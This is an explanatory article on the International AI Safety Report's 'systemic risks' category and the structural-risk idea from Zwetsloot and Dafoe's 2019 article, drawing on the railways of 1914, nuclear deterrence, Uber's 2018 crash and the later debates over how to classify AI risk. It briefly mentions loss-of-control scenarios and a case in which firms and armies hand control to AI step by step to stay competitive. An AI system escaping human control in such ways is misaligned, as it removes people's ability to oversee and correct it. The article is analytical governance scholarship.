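# Systemic Risks in the International AI Safety Report and the Idea of Structural Risk

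## The report and the question asked of it

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on what advanced artificial intelligence can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments agreed to support it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Independent experts write the report with advice from a panel nominated by governments and international bodies, and they do not recommend policies. They sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which needs the most explanation.

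### Mandate and authorship

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed a global expert panel on AI the week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. He modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). At the summit, he announced that every country had committed to nominate experts and that Bengio would be the chair.

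The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the last day of the summit, sets out the terms of the work. The experts were to review research on the risks and capabilities of "frontier" AI models, meaning the most capable ones. They were to summarise the best existing work and identify research priorities, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. Because of the ban on new material, the writers can select, define and arrange what other researchers have published, but they cannot put forward a theory of their own. If little has been published on an idea, the report will probably contain little on it too, whatever the writers think of it.

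The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 96 contributing experts. They included a writing group, senior advisers (among them the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan) and the Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy) each had one member on the panel. Some members were academics and others were officials, such as the American member, from the Department of Commerce, and the EU's, from the European AI Office.

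The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page that accompanied publication, denies that government or industry influenced the content. This claim is about who decided the content, and it is easier to defend than a claim that neither had any input. The UK's AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text, but the writers considered the comments and kept the final say. The panel had a smaller role than its prominence suggests. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) describes that role as technical feedback only, with no endorsement of any policy or regulatory approach.

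The second edition has a similar organisation and some different people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers and reports over 100 contributing experts. Every country on the previous year's panel is listed again except the United States. The report also thanks several dozen informal reviewers, including Allan Dafoe, co-author of a 2019 article on AI risk that is important to the discussion below. This shows that he had contact with the project in 2026, but not that he shaped its categories, which were already in print by then.

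Both editions carry a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments behind it. In the 2025 edition, the experts added that they still disagreed on several questions, large and small. A sentence in the report is therefore good evidence of what this group was willing to publish, but poor evidence of what Bengio or any other contributor personally believes.

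### The editions

| Edition | Published | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| 2025 report | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they imply for risks |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 2026 report | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 |

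The launch release from the International AI Safety Report (2026) calls the 2026 report the second edition, so the official count leaves out the Interim Report and the two updates. The field changes faster than new editions appear. The 2025 report covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well ahead of anything the text described, and Bengio added a chair's note to say so. According to a release from the International AI Safety Report, the later updates were meant to keep decision-makers current between editions.

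Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Its seven domains range from the science of AI through the economy and human rights to culture and child safety. The International AI Safety Report covers less ground, and its scope narrowed further in 2026. Bengio and colleagues limited that year's edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's work. It includes two systemic risks, down from six in 2025.

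### General-purpose AI, from model to deployment

Every edition covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and working through a programming problem. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for a single task or a few similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The 2025 report applies this definition rather broadly. It counts AlphaFold-3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can use it for many distinct tasks within that one field. General-purpose AI, which already exists, is also distinct from "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a possible future AI that would match or surpass people at almost all mental work.

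The 2025 report excludes the risks of narrow AI and draws on them only for evidence, though a program that screens job applicants unfairly or an autonomous weapon can do serious damage. Its stated reason is that general-purpose AI had advanced fastest and researchers had studied its risks less. The report also leaves out the benefits of AI and the question of how different approaches to regulation might speed up or slow down its development and adoption.

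The definition of systemic risk depends on a distinction between a model, a system and the deployment of that system. A *model* is the mathematical core of an AI product, which developers train on a very large amount of data. A *system* combines one or more models with an interface, content filters and other components so that people can use it. In the report's example, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. *Deployment* comes later, when a company puts the system into use and customers, employers, schools and hospitals start to rely on it.

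Researchers can test a model in a laboratory by asking it for instructions to make a toxin, or by setting it a thousand medical questions and counting the wrong answers. The effects of deployment are harder to test this way because they depend on how many people use the system, what they use it for, and what they stop doing as a result. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people now use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population does, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A model has the same capabilities in all of these places, but its effects on a labour market, or on a country's dependence on a few foreign companies, can be very different from one place to the next.

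### The three categories

The writers sort risks by the way the harm comes about, and not by who suffers it or how badly.

Malicious use, the easiest category to grasp, means using AI in order to do harm. For example, a criminal clones the voice of a person's relative or employer, then phones and asks for money. The International AI Safety Report 2025 describes bank executives who transferred millions and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to callers they took for loved ones in need. Nobody knows how common this is. Most of the evidence is anecdotal, because banks are reluctant to admit that they have fallen for such a call and embarrassed victims of other kinds of fake content also keep quiet. Malicious use also includes cyberattacks, the manipulation of public opinion and help with biological or chemical weapons.

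A malfunction is a case in which nobody means any harm but the system fails to do what its developer or user intended. For example, someone describes a symptom to a chatbot and receives a fluent but false answer. Part of the problem is that users often do not know a product's limits, and impressive test results can mislead them further. Models that passed medical examinations have shown clear limitations on closer evaluation and in real use. The International AI Safety Report also puts loss of control in this category, meaning scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

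The 2025 report defines systemic risks as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". The EU's AI Act uses the term differently, for risks that stem from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and both editions of the report include a note on the difference. The plainest example of a systemic risk in the report's sense is falling demand for a kind of work. The report cites a study of an online freelance marketplace, which found that four months after its release, ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs on offer by 2% and writers' monthly earnings on the platform by 5.2%.

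This evidence covers only one marketplace over a few months, so it cannot show what will happen to writers in general or to overall employment. A year later Bengio and colleagues reported no effect on overall employment, though they did find some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations, including writing. The example still illustrates the category, because no one in it acts with malice and an engineer would find no fault in the model. The writers lose income because the system works well enough and many clients, each with a sensible reason, make the same choice at about the same time.

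A single product could fall under all three headings. A voice generator might help a fraudster, misread a dosage aloud to a patient, and give a studio a reason to stop hiring voice actors. The systemic category differs from the other two because its harms have no identifiable point at which something goes wrong, such as the fraudster's decision or the machine's error. It also fits the mandate a little awkwardly, since the mandate asked for a review of the risks of frontier AI *models*, while systemic risks are defined as going beyond the capabilities of individual models.

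### The question

In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to the common division of AI risk into misuse and accidents. They added a third category, "structure", for how AI changes the environment and incentives people act in, and how these in turn shape AI. The 2025 International AI Safety Report divides risk in a very similar way. Its malicious use category corresponds to misuse, its malfunctions category corresponds to accidents, and its third category, systemic risks, also covers harms that come from neither malicious use nor malfunction. This similarity suggests that the report's international group of scientists, backed by some thirty governments, may have taken up the structural idea.

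But a category can hold the same place in a scheme without resting on the same reasoning. Someone could fill a third category with the social harms that do not fit in the other two, without asking what AI does to anyone's incentives. Someone could also reason carefully about incentives and put the result elsewhere, for instance in a chapter on why companies find it hard to manage risk. The writers may also have found their category in a source that had nothing to do with the 2019 article. Even an omission would be hard to interpret, because their mandate confines them to existing research and they decided to leave aside the effects of regulation on the pace of AI. Since a likeness between two lists cannot decide among these possibilities, it is better to take the documents in order of date, from the 2019 article and the arguments over it, through the drafting of 2023 and 2024, to the reports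 of 2025 and 2026, and to look at what the writers defined, cited and left out at each step.

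## The 2019 proposal: misuse, accidents and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) set out the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article for *Lawfare*, a website on law and national security. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford. Governments had by then adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, and Canada and France had just launched an international panel on AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe welcomed this attention to risk but worried that policymakers would look for it in too few places. Their article relies on argument and a handful of examples, with no data or formal model.

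### The last step in the causal chain

By 2019 most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Those worried about misuse, such as a faked political video or a drone turned into a bomb that finds its own target, discussed whether to review AI research before publication to keep dangerous capabilities from the wrong hands. Those worried about accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road, tried to make systems easier to interpret, so that humans could see roughly why a system acted as it did, and more robust, so that it would not fail catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions.

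Zwetsloot and Dafoe found this division useful but incomplete. They argued that both halves focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The remedies then target that same step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous products and punishment for culprits. Often the chain is much longer, and a government could step in much earlier. A technology can also make harm more likely by changing the conditions in which people make decisions, even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it.

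They illustrate this with the railways of 1914. European armies relied on trains to reach the front, and the schedules interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and fully or risk being caught unready. A leader who feared an attack therefore had a reason to mobilise before he was sure one was coming, and so did the neighbours watching him. On this reading, a series of largely defensive decisions produced a general war, although nobody had misused the trains and they ran properly. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

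Historians still argue over how far railway timetables caused the war, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) reviews the dispute. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military machinery overwhelmed diplomacy, partly because the governments had given so little thought to the terms of a possible settlement. Dale Copeland thinks that Germany wanted a continental war because this might be its last chance to fight before Russia became too strong, and that the exact order in which the powers mobilised is a distraction. If Copeland is right, the timetables explain little about why the war began, although a shift in power that made German leaders feel short of time is itself a kind of structural pressure. The argument about AI depends only on the weaker claim that a technology can work as intended and still push its users towards disaster. The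 railways show how that could happen, although it remains uncertain whether they had that effect in 1914.

### Agency and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe take the word "structure" from the social sciences, where it is contrasted with agency, meaning what particular people or organisations choose to do. The two differ in what would have to change for the harm to become much less likely. Someone thinking in terms of misuse would change a malicious person's motives or take away his access to the technology, while someone thinking in terms of accidents would make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases, better conduct by a single agent would greatly reduce the danger. Someone thinking structurally assumes that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be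 more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

This assumption concerns the level of risk, not any single event. Stopping the skier who set off an avalanche would have prevented it at that moment, but the slope would still be dangerous for the next skier. The assumption can also be false. Some dangers do come from one reckless firm, and the older way of thinking works well for those.

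The article includes several questions for judging whether a technology increases structural risk. Does it blur the line between attack and defence, making aggressors harder to recognise? Does it create capabilities that spread easily and have both peaceful and harmful uses? Does it increase uncertainty? Does it create a trade-off between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance? Does it make competition seem winner-take-all?

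The paper mostly describes structure as a "perspective" that should complement accidents and misuse, though its title suggests three categories of the same kind. As perspectives, all three can apply to the same harm, so an analyst doesn't have to assign it to just one, and an accident can have structural causes. But the paper also uses the term "structural risks", which suggests a separate category, and later critics of the triad criticized the overlap.

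### How AI changes structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish two directions of influence. In the first, AI changes political, social or economic conditions in ways that pressure decision-makers, including competent and well-meaning ones, to make costly or risky choices.

Their fullest example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters a nuclear attack by keeping a secure second-strike capability, which is a set of weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and could be fired in return. States protect these weapons by making them hard to find, for example by putting them on submarines. AI, combined with other new technologies, might process data well enough to let some states track the hidden weapons and perhaps destroy them. A state that feared this would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, before it lost the ability to retaliate, even if it did not want war. Its opponent could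 foresee this and would feel similar pressure to escalate.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI would have raised the risk of war even if the war that followed involved no AI. The tracking does not have to work, because the fear that it might is enough to create the pressure. That makes the danger hard to disprove and hard to measure. They say only that the scenario deserves careful attention and that its plausibility remains to be seen.

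The cybersecurity dilemma works in a similar way. States have reasons to break into each other's networks in advance, partly for defence, so that they can see an attack coming. The rival cannot easily tell this from preparation for an attack. Many analysts worry that AI will strengthen attackers more than defenders. If it does, each state will have more reason to break in early and to escalate quickly once a crisis begins.

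The article then turns from security to three social and economic harms, which it covers in a single sentence. AI could lead to monopolistic markets if it creates increasing returns to scale, which favour firms that are already large. It could displace workers if it makes replacing labour with capital more attractive, and it could erode privacy if it makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell. The article counts these mechanisms as structural because each involves a change in someone's incentives. It gives no evidence that any of these changes had happened, or of how large they might be. The 2025 report includes the same three subjects among its systemic risks, but whether it also includes the mechanisms is a separate question.

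### How structure changes AI

In the second direction, existing conditions influence how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say this can create risks that look at first like ordinary accidents or misuse.

The article's main example is the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Commentators first blamed the car's "brittle" vision. According to the article, the car detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off emergency braking because an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

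This account matches a 2018 Business Insider investigation, down to the phrase "dangerous trade-offs with safety". Business Insider had spoken to seven current and former employees and read internal documents. Managers were planning a demonstration ride for the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. A product document called for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration planned for the end of the year. Two days after it was sent out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. But they said they were doing this for safety, because sudden manoeuvres could startle other drivers, and they expected the human safety driver to deal with any real emergency. One employee said that a gentler car might also give a smoother ride. The evidence that rivalry explains the braking decision is therefore the timing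 of two emails and the word of insiders, most of them unnamed.

Nine months after the article, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its official findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which gives a more technical history. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. It dropped the record of her movements whenever the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she was crossing the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms.

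The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

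Zwetsloot and Dafoe were thus probably right that a working emergency brake would have saved her, but they were more certain than the evidence allowed at the time. MIT Technology Review reported that the preliminary findings of 2018 had left the question open. They were also too quick to set the vision problem aside. Competition does not appear in the NTSB's statement of the probable cause and contributing factors. The probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was streaming a television show on her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). This is very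 close to the article's complaint about last causal steps, but the actions and decisions he meant were mainly those of one company.

The crash partly fits the claim that a change in one agent would leave the risk about the same. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision, so in that sense the outcome depended on one person. But she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand, and the NTSB regards long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising a machine that usually works, so another driver might well have lapsed too. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one, which, Business Insider reported, let it log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers. The whole industry then measured progress by miles driven without human help. Uber later conceded that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives",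 since a driver who feels pressure to keep the count up may hesitate to take the wheel. The industry's shared measure of progress is better evidence for a structural reading than the braking decision is.

But Uber also lowered the risk on its own. After the crash it put a second person back in the car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency brake on. The NTSB said that the braking change reduced the risks and that the other two changes began to repair the company's oversight. The crash is a good example of an accident with causes well before the final step, but a weaker example of a risk that no single actor can do much about.

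The second example fits that description better. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense until 2017, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He told a conference in 2017 that he was starting to believe AI would change the nature of war, Breaking Defense (2017) reported. While in office he said that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill, except for things that happen faster than a person can react, according to the NZ Herald. He thought authoritarian governments might find such weapons more attractive because they let a handful of leaders act without relying on many soldiers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote his view that the United States would give machines the authority to kill only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed".

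Work's remark shows how a careful person could approve a weapon he considers unsafe, though it is one official's forecast and is not evidence that any state had abandoned restraint. His caution depends on that of his adversaries, and theirs may depend on his. Better engineering would reduce accidents but would not remove the pressure to deploy early, so the article concludes that safety is a political problem as well as a technical one.

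### Two remedies

The article's first proposal is to bring more kinds of people into AI policy. In 2019, those who worried about misuse looked for lessons in fields such as biotechnology, where the same research can be used for good or harm. Those who worried about accidents looked to machine-learning engineers, and many projects also included ethicists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, who spend much of their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody necessarily intended, such as climate change, segregation and war. They also blamed social scientists themselves, who outside economics had mostly been slow to take an interest in AI. These scholars and technical experts would need to work together, since a historian would need technical help to understand what a given system makes possible.

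The second proposal is to create or adapt collective norms and institutions. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can set rules and assign legal liability for everyone at once. The main obstacle, according to the paper, is that regulators lack money and competence. The Uber case partly supports this. Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval before testing, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary, so the NTSB recommended making them compulsory.

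Countries have no legitimate authority above them, so they have to agree among themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that this takes a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means of checking compliance, and political means of punishing violations. Even then, an agreement may fail. Their two precedents are the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union each remained open to retaliation. They note that such arrangements may work only for a while, and the United States left the missile treaty in 2002. Verification could be harder with AI than with missile defences, because two weapons may look identical from outside while only one can fire without human approval.

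### Four questions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument yields four questions to ask of any account of an AI risk, although they do not provide a checklist for deciding whether someone has treated a risk structurally.

1. Would the harm occur with no misuse and no malfunction?
2. Would the risk persist if any one actor behaved better?
3. Does the account show incentives changing, and in which direction does the influence run, from AI to structure or from structure to AI?
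4. Does the remedy need collective action?

The first question is whether the harm could occur without an accident or obvious misuse. It comes from the railway example and from the 2019 paper's remark that AI could harm society even if neither occurred. Answering "no" does not rule out a structural risk, since the Uber crash involved both a software failure and a negligent driver and is still the paper's leading example of the second direction. Answering "yes" is not enough to establish one, because many harms come from products that work properly.

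The second question is their point about the single agent, and applying it takes some care over who counts as an actor. Replacing the safety driver in Tempe would have had little effect on the danger of Uber's testing, but changing Uber's policy would have had a large one. The third question separates a structural account from a list of harms. "AI will put people out of work" names a harm. A structural account describes a mechanism that a researcher can test, such as "AI makes it cheaper to replace workers with software, so a firm that keeps its staff will lose business to one that does not." This is the most demanding of the four questions and the one a short survey is most likely to fail.

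The fourth question follows from the second proposed remedy. The article says coordinated change is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one, so a structural account of a risk can still leave useful things for one company or government to do.

### Ten developers

An invented example shows why the second and fourth questions belong together. Ten developers are building powerful AI systems, and each has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in the coming year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten avoid an accident is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so the chance of at least one accident is 40.1%.

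Suppose one of the ten developers does much more testing and cuts its own chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. The chance of at least one accident becomes 1 − (0.95⁹ × 0.99), or 37.6%, which is only 2.5 percentage points lower than before, even though the developer has cut its own risk by four-fifths. If all ten do the same, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

No developer has a financial reason to test first. Suppose extra testing costs each of ten developers $3 million, and a serious accident at any of them would cost every one $50 million because customers would turn against the whole industry. A developer that tests alone lowers the chance of such an accident by 2.5 percentage points, which reduces its expected loss by about $1.3 million and leaves it about $1.7 million worse off. If all ten test, each reduces its expected loss by about $15.3 million for the same $3 million. But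 even if the other nine already test, the last developer would reduce its expected loss by only about $1.8 million by joining them. Skipping the tests is therefore cheaper whatever the others do, so all ten skip them and end up worse off than if all had tested. The incentive to skip is stronger still if customers leave a slow developer for a faster one. These figures also leave out the harm to the public, which economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it.

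Game theorists call this pattern a Prisoner's Dilemma. In his introduction to the 1914 debate with colleagues, Robert Jervis recalls that when he explains it to new students, one occasionally asks, "Who put the people in this situation?", which is a question about structure. A legislature could change the developers' situation by making any developer that causes an accident pay a further $50 million. Cutting its own risk from 5% to 1% would then save a developer another $2 million in expected costs, or $3.3 million in all. Testing would be worth its cost even for a developer that tested alone, without any developer having to become more public-spirited. But a single legislature can do this only for developers within its reach, and if the ten were governments, there would be no legislature over them.

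The result depends on the number of developers and how the risk is spread among them. With only two developers at 5% each, the chance of an accident is 9.75%. Either one can make a large difference alone, because cutting its own risk to 1% reduces the total to 5.95%. If nine of the ten developers carry a 1% risk and the tenth carries 30%, the chance of at least one accident is 36.1%. That is close to the total in the original example, but almost all of it comes from one company. A regulator could reduce the total to 9.6% by getting that company alone to cut its risk to 1%.

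## How the structural idea was developed and disputed after 2019

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure mainly as a way of asking questions about any AI risk, but their phrase "structural risks" was easy to read as the name of a kind of risk. Within five months other researchers were using it that way, and by 2022 it was listed as a third kind alongside accidents and misuse. Some of the idea's strongest supporters then began to doubt that the phrase named a group of risks.

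### How a perspective became a third kind of risk

The change was already visible in July 2019. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an OpenAI paper, that responsible companies should guard against safety failures, misuse and structural risks. They described structural risks as those that "don't quite fit under narrow definitions of accident and misuse". In a footnote, they explained that they used the term for the broader impact of AI on society and its institutions. Their examples were joblessness, military conflict and threats to political and social institutions.

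This definition leaves out half of the 2019 proposal, which concerned how existing conditions influence the people who build AI. Yet most of the paper by Askell and colleagues is about that influence. They argue that careful testing takes money and may lose a company the advantage of being first to market. Each company might prefer a safer industry and still hurry, because it fears that the others will. The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation easier, such as high trust between developers and small losses for a company that holds back when others don't. They also concede that being first may bring little advantage in AI, in which case companies have less reason to race. All of this is structural reasoning, but the paper discusses it under the heading of competition and uses the term "structural risks" for a short list of social harms.

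Four months later, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), a group at the London company Cervest, kept the structural perspective but called the risks "systemic" in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*. They contrasted the "agency" approach of looking for someone to hold accountable with the "structural" approach of looking for "systemic risks" that come from neither accidents nor malicious use. Their example of what the agency approach misses is Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used personal data for political advertising. Public anger and regulators' attention focused on the illegal sharing of the data, so AI-driven political targeting remained available to anyone who obtained data lawfully.

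Schim van der Loeff and colleagues give a more detailed hypothetical example, in which an AI platform forecasts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows a tenth of the world's maize. The direct loss would be 2% of world supply, but the forecast itself could raise prices, lead growers to hoard, and give a strong country a reason to seize a weaker neighbour's farmland. The platform is accurate and nobody abuses it, and the harm comes from how other people respond to the forecast. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues also call the AI race itself a systemic risk. Their usage shows that a writer in 2019 could use "systemic" to mean the full structural idea, though it doesn't show where the International AI Safety Report got the word.

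By 2022 the three-part list could be used without defending it. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) analysed Article 9 of the EU's draft law, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system. He says in the introduction that AI can cause accident, misuse and structural risks, and that organisations developing or deploying AI need to manage them. He cites the 2019 article for structural risks in a footnote.

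Schuett mentions structural risk in one introductory sentence and does not develop the idea. Oddly, that sentence puts structural risk among the things a single organisation should manage, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe had introduced the idea for cases in which better conduct by a single organisation would change little. A provider could write in its Article 9 documents that a rival's schedule is pushing it to release early, but it could not remove the rival.

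Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, sort the three kinds of risk by cause. Misuse risks come from deliberate harmful use, accident risks from a glitch, fault or oversight, and structural risks from how a system shapes its broader environment. This definition of structural risk, too, covers only how AI affects society, not how society affects AI.

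Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen ask how existing AI could act as an existential risk factor, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for something that may not destroy humanity's long-term potential itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to it. For instance, social media feeds that AI ranks for engagement may polarise voters, who then elect representatives who refuse to compromise and fail to pass laws on pandemics or climate change. In another example, two states come to believe that they are in an AI arms race. Whether or not the belief was true at the start, it gives each state a reason to skip safety precautions and to divert money and attention from other dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these chains as a diagram and offer them as a hypothesis. They do not estimate how strong any link is, so the diagram shows which paths are conceivable but not which ones matter.

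### Clarke and Whittlestone's correction

Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, noticed that people were using "structural risk" for several different ideas. He and Jess Whittlestone wrote a short post to sort them out, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They say that the loose usage does no harm if the point is only that technology can hurt people without malice or incompetence, but that it matters when someone claims that a certain share of existential risk from AI is structural, or that structural risk deserves a certain share of the effort.

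They treat structure primarily as a perspective that anyone can take on any risk, including an accident or a case of misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of risk is structural. They suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures. These questions can be answered, at least in principle, without first assigning the risk to a category.

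They then acknowledge that the perspective draws attention to two groups of risks, which match the two directions of influence in the 2019 article. The first is "AI risks with structural causes". The second is "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", meaning harms whose immediate cause need not involve AI. They give eight examples and say whether malice or incompetence plays a part in each.

| Example | Direction of influence | Malice or incompetence |
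|---|---|---|
| Uber's 2018 crash | Structure to AI | Some incompetence |
| Researchers release language models for the sake of reputation, and others use them for mass misinformation | Structure to AI | Some malice |
| Firms and armies hand control to AI step by step in order to stay competitive | Structure to AI | Neither needed |
| Cheap misinformation makes it harder to coordinate in a crisis | AI to structure | Some malice |
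| AI speeds up risky science, and the results reach people who want to do damage | AI to structure | Some malice |
| AI locates hidden nuclear forces and weakens deterrence | AI to structure | Neither needed |
| AI makes surveillance more rewarding, and privacy erodes | AI to structure | Neither needed |
| AI favours large firms, and markets become monopolistic | AI to structure | Neither needed |

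Only four of the eight examples can happen without malice or incompetence. If structural risk covered only what misuse and accidents leave out, the other four would be classified as misuse or accidents, including the Uber crash, the 2019 article's leading example. Clarke and Whittlestone mention an alternative in a footnote: one could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided one says so and accepts that the category has vague boundaries.

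Clarke later became more doubtful about sorting harms by cause. A reader objected to the post's remark that the Uber crash could be "well-described" as an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised the car would probably become less safe and had chosen looking good over safety. Clarke agreed that the crash was not simply an accident and said he would now drop "well-described". He wrote that when something goes wrong, the cause can be malintent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could still sort by whichever cause was "mostly" responsible, but it is unclear what "mostly" means, and he had come to think the sorting was unnecessary and confusing.

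The Uber case supports him. Insiders pointed to pressure from above and the engineers pointed to safety, so how much of the decision was due to incentives and how much to poor judgement depends on whom one believes. But the borders of accident and misuse are just as hard to draw, since someone has to decide how much negligence turns an accident into something worse. This difficulty weakens any scheme that puts each harm under one heading, but it doesn't affect Clarke and Whittlestone's question about how important incentives are in a particular case.

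### Krueger, Shah and the matter of blame

In January 2023 the AI safety researcher David Krueger criticized the older terms "accident" and "misuse" on different grounds in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), which concerns existential risk ("x-risk"). He thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so excuses the people who researched, built or deployed the technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Most people, he writes, are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

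He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them. He considers this the default for any technology with large externalities and compares AI risk to climate change. He later added that he objects less to the two words than to treating them as the only possibilities.

Krueger also claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is "structural", and in the next line he recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer. But their post rules out this kind of claim about the majority of risk. The two are consistent only if he means that incentives are an important part of the cause in most of the ways AI could destroy humanity. This weaker claim is enough for his argument.

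The replies were mainly about whether an accident can be somebody's fault. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that the word "accident" invites blame when applied to technology. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was much more likely to let people off, since it suggests that the problem was in the structure and no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought that structural risk was often the better description of reality. He worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think that developers need only be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

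In another comment, Seb Farquhar read the post as a claim about negligence. On his reading, much of the danger lies in events that nobody intends but somebody negligently allows, which fall between "accident" and "misuse". The law already has terms for such cases. Krueger's post included a slide on legal notions of culpability, and a commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed five steps: intent, a known side effect, recklessness about a known chance of harm, negligence about a chance one should have known, and accident. Such a scale describes one person's state of mind better than "accident" or "misuse" does, but it leaves out the pressure the person was under.

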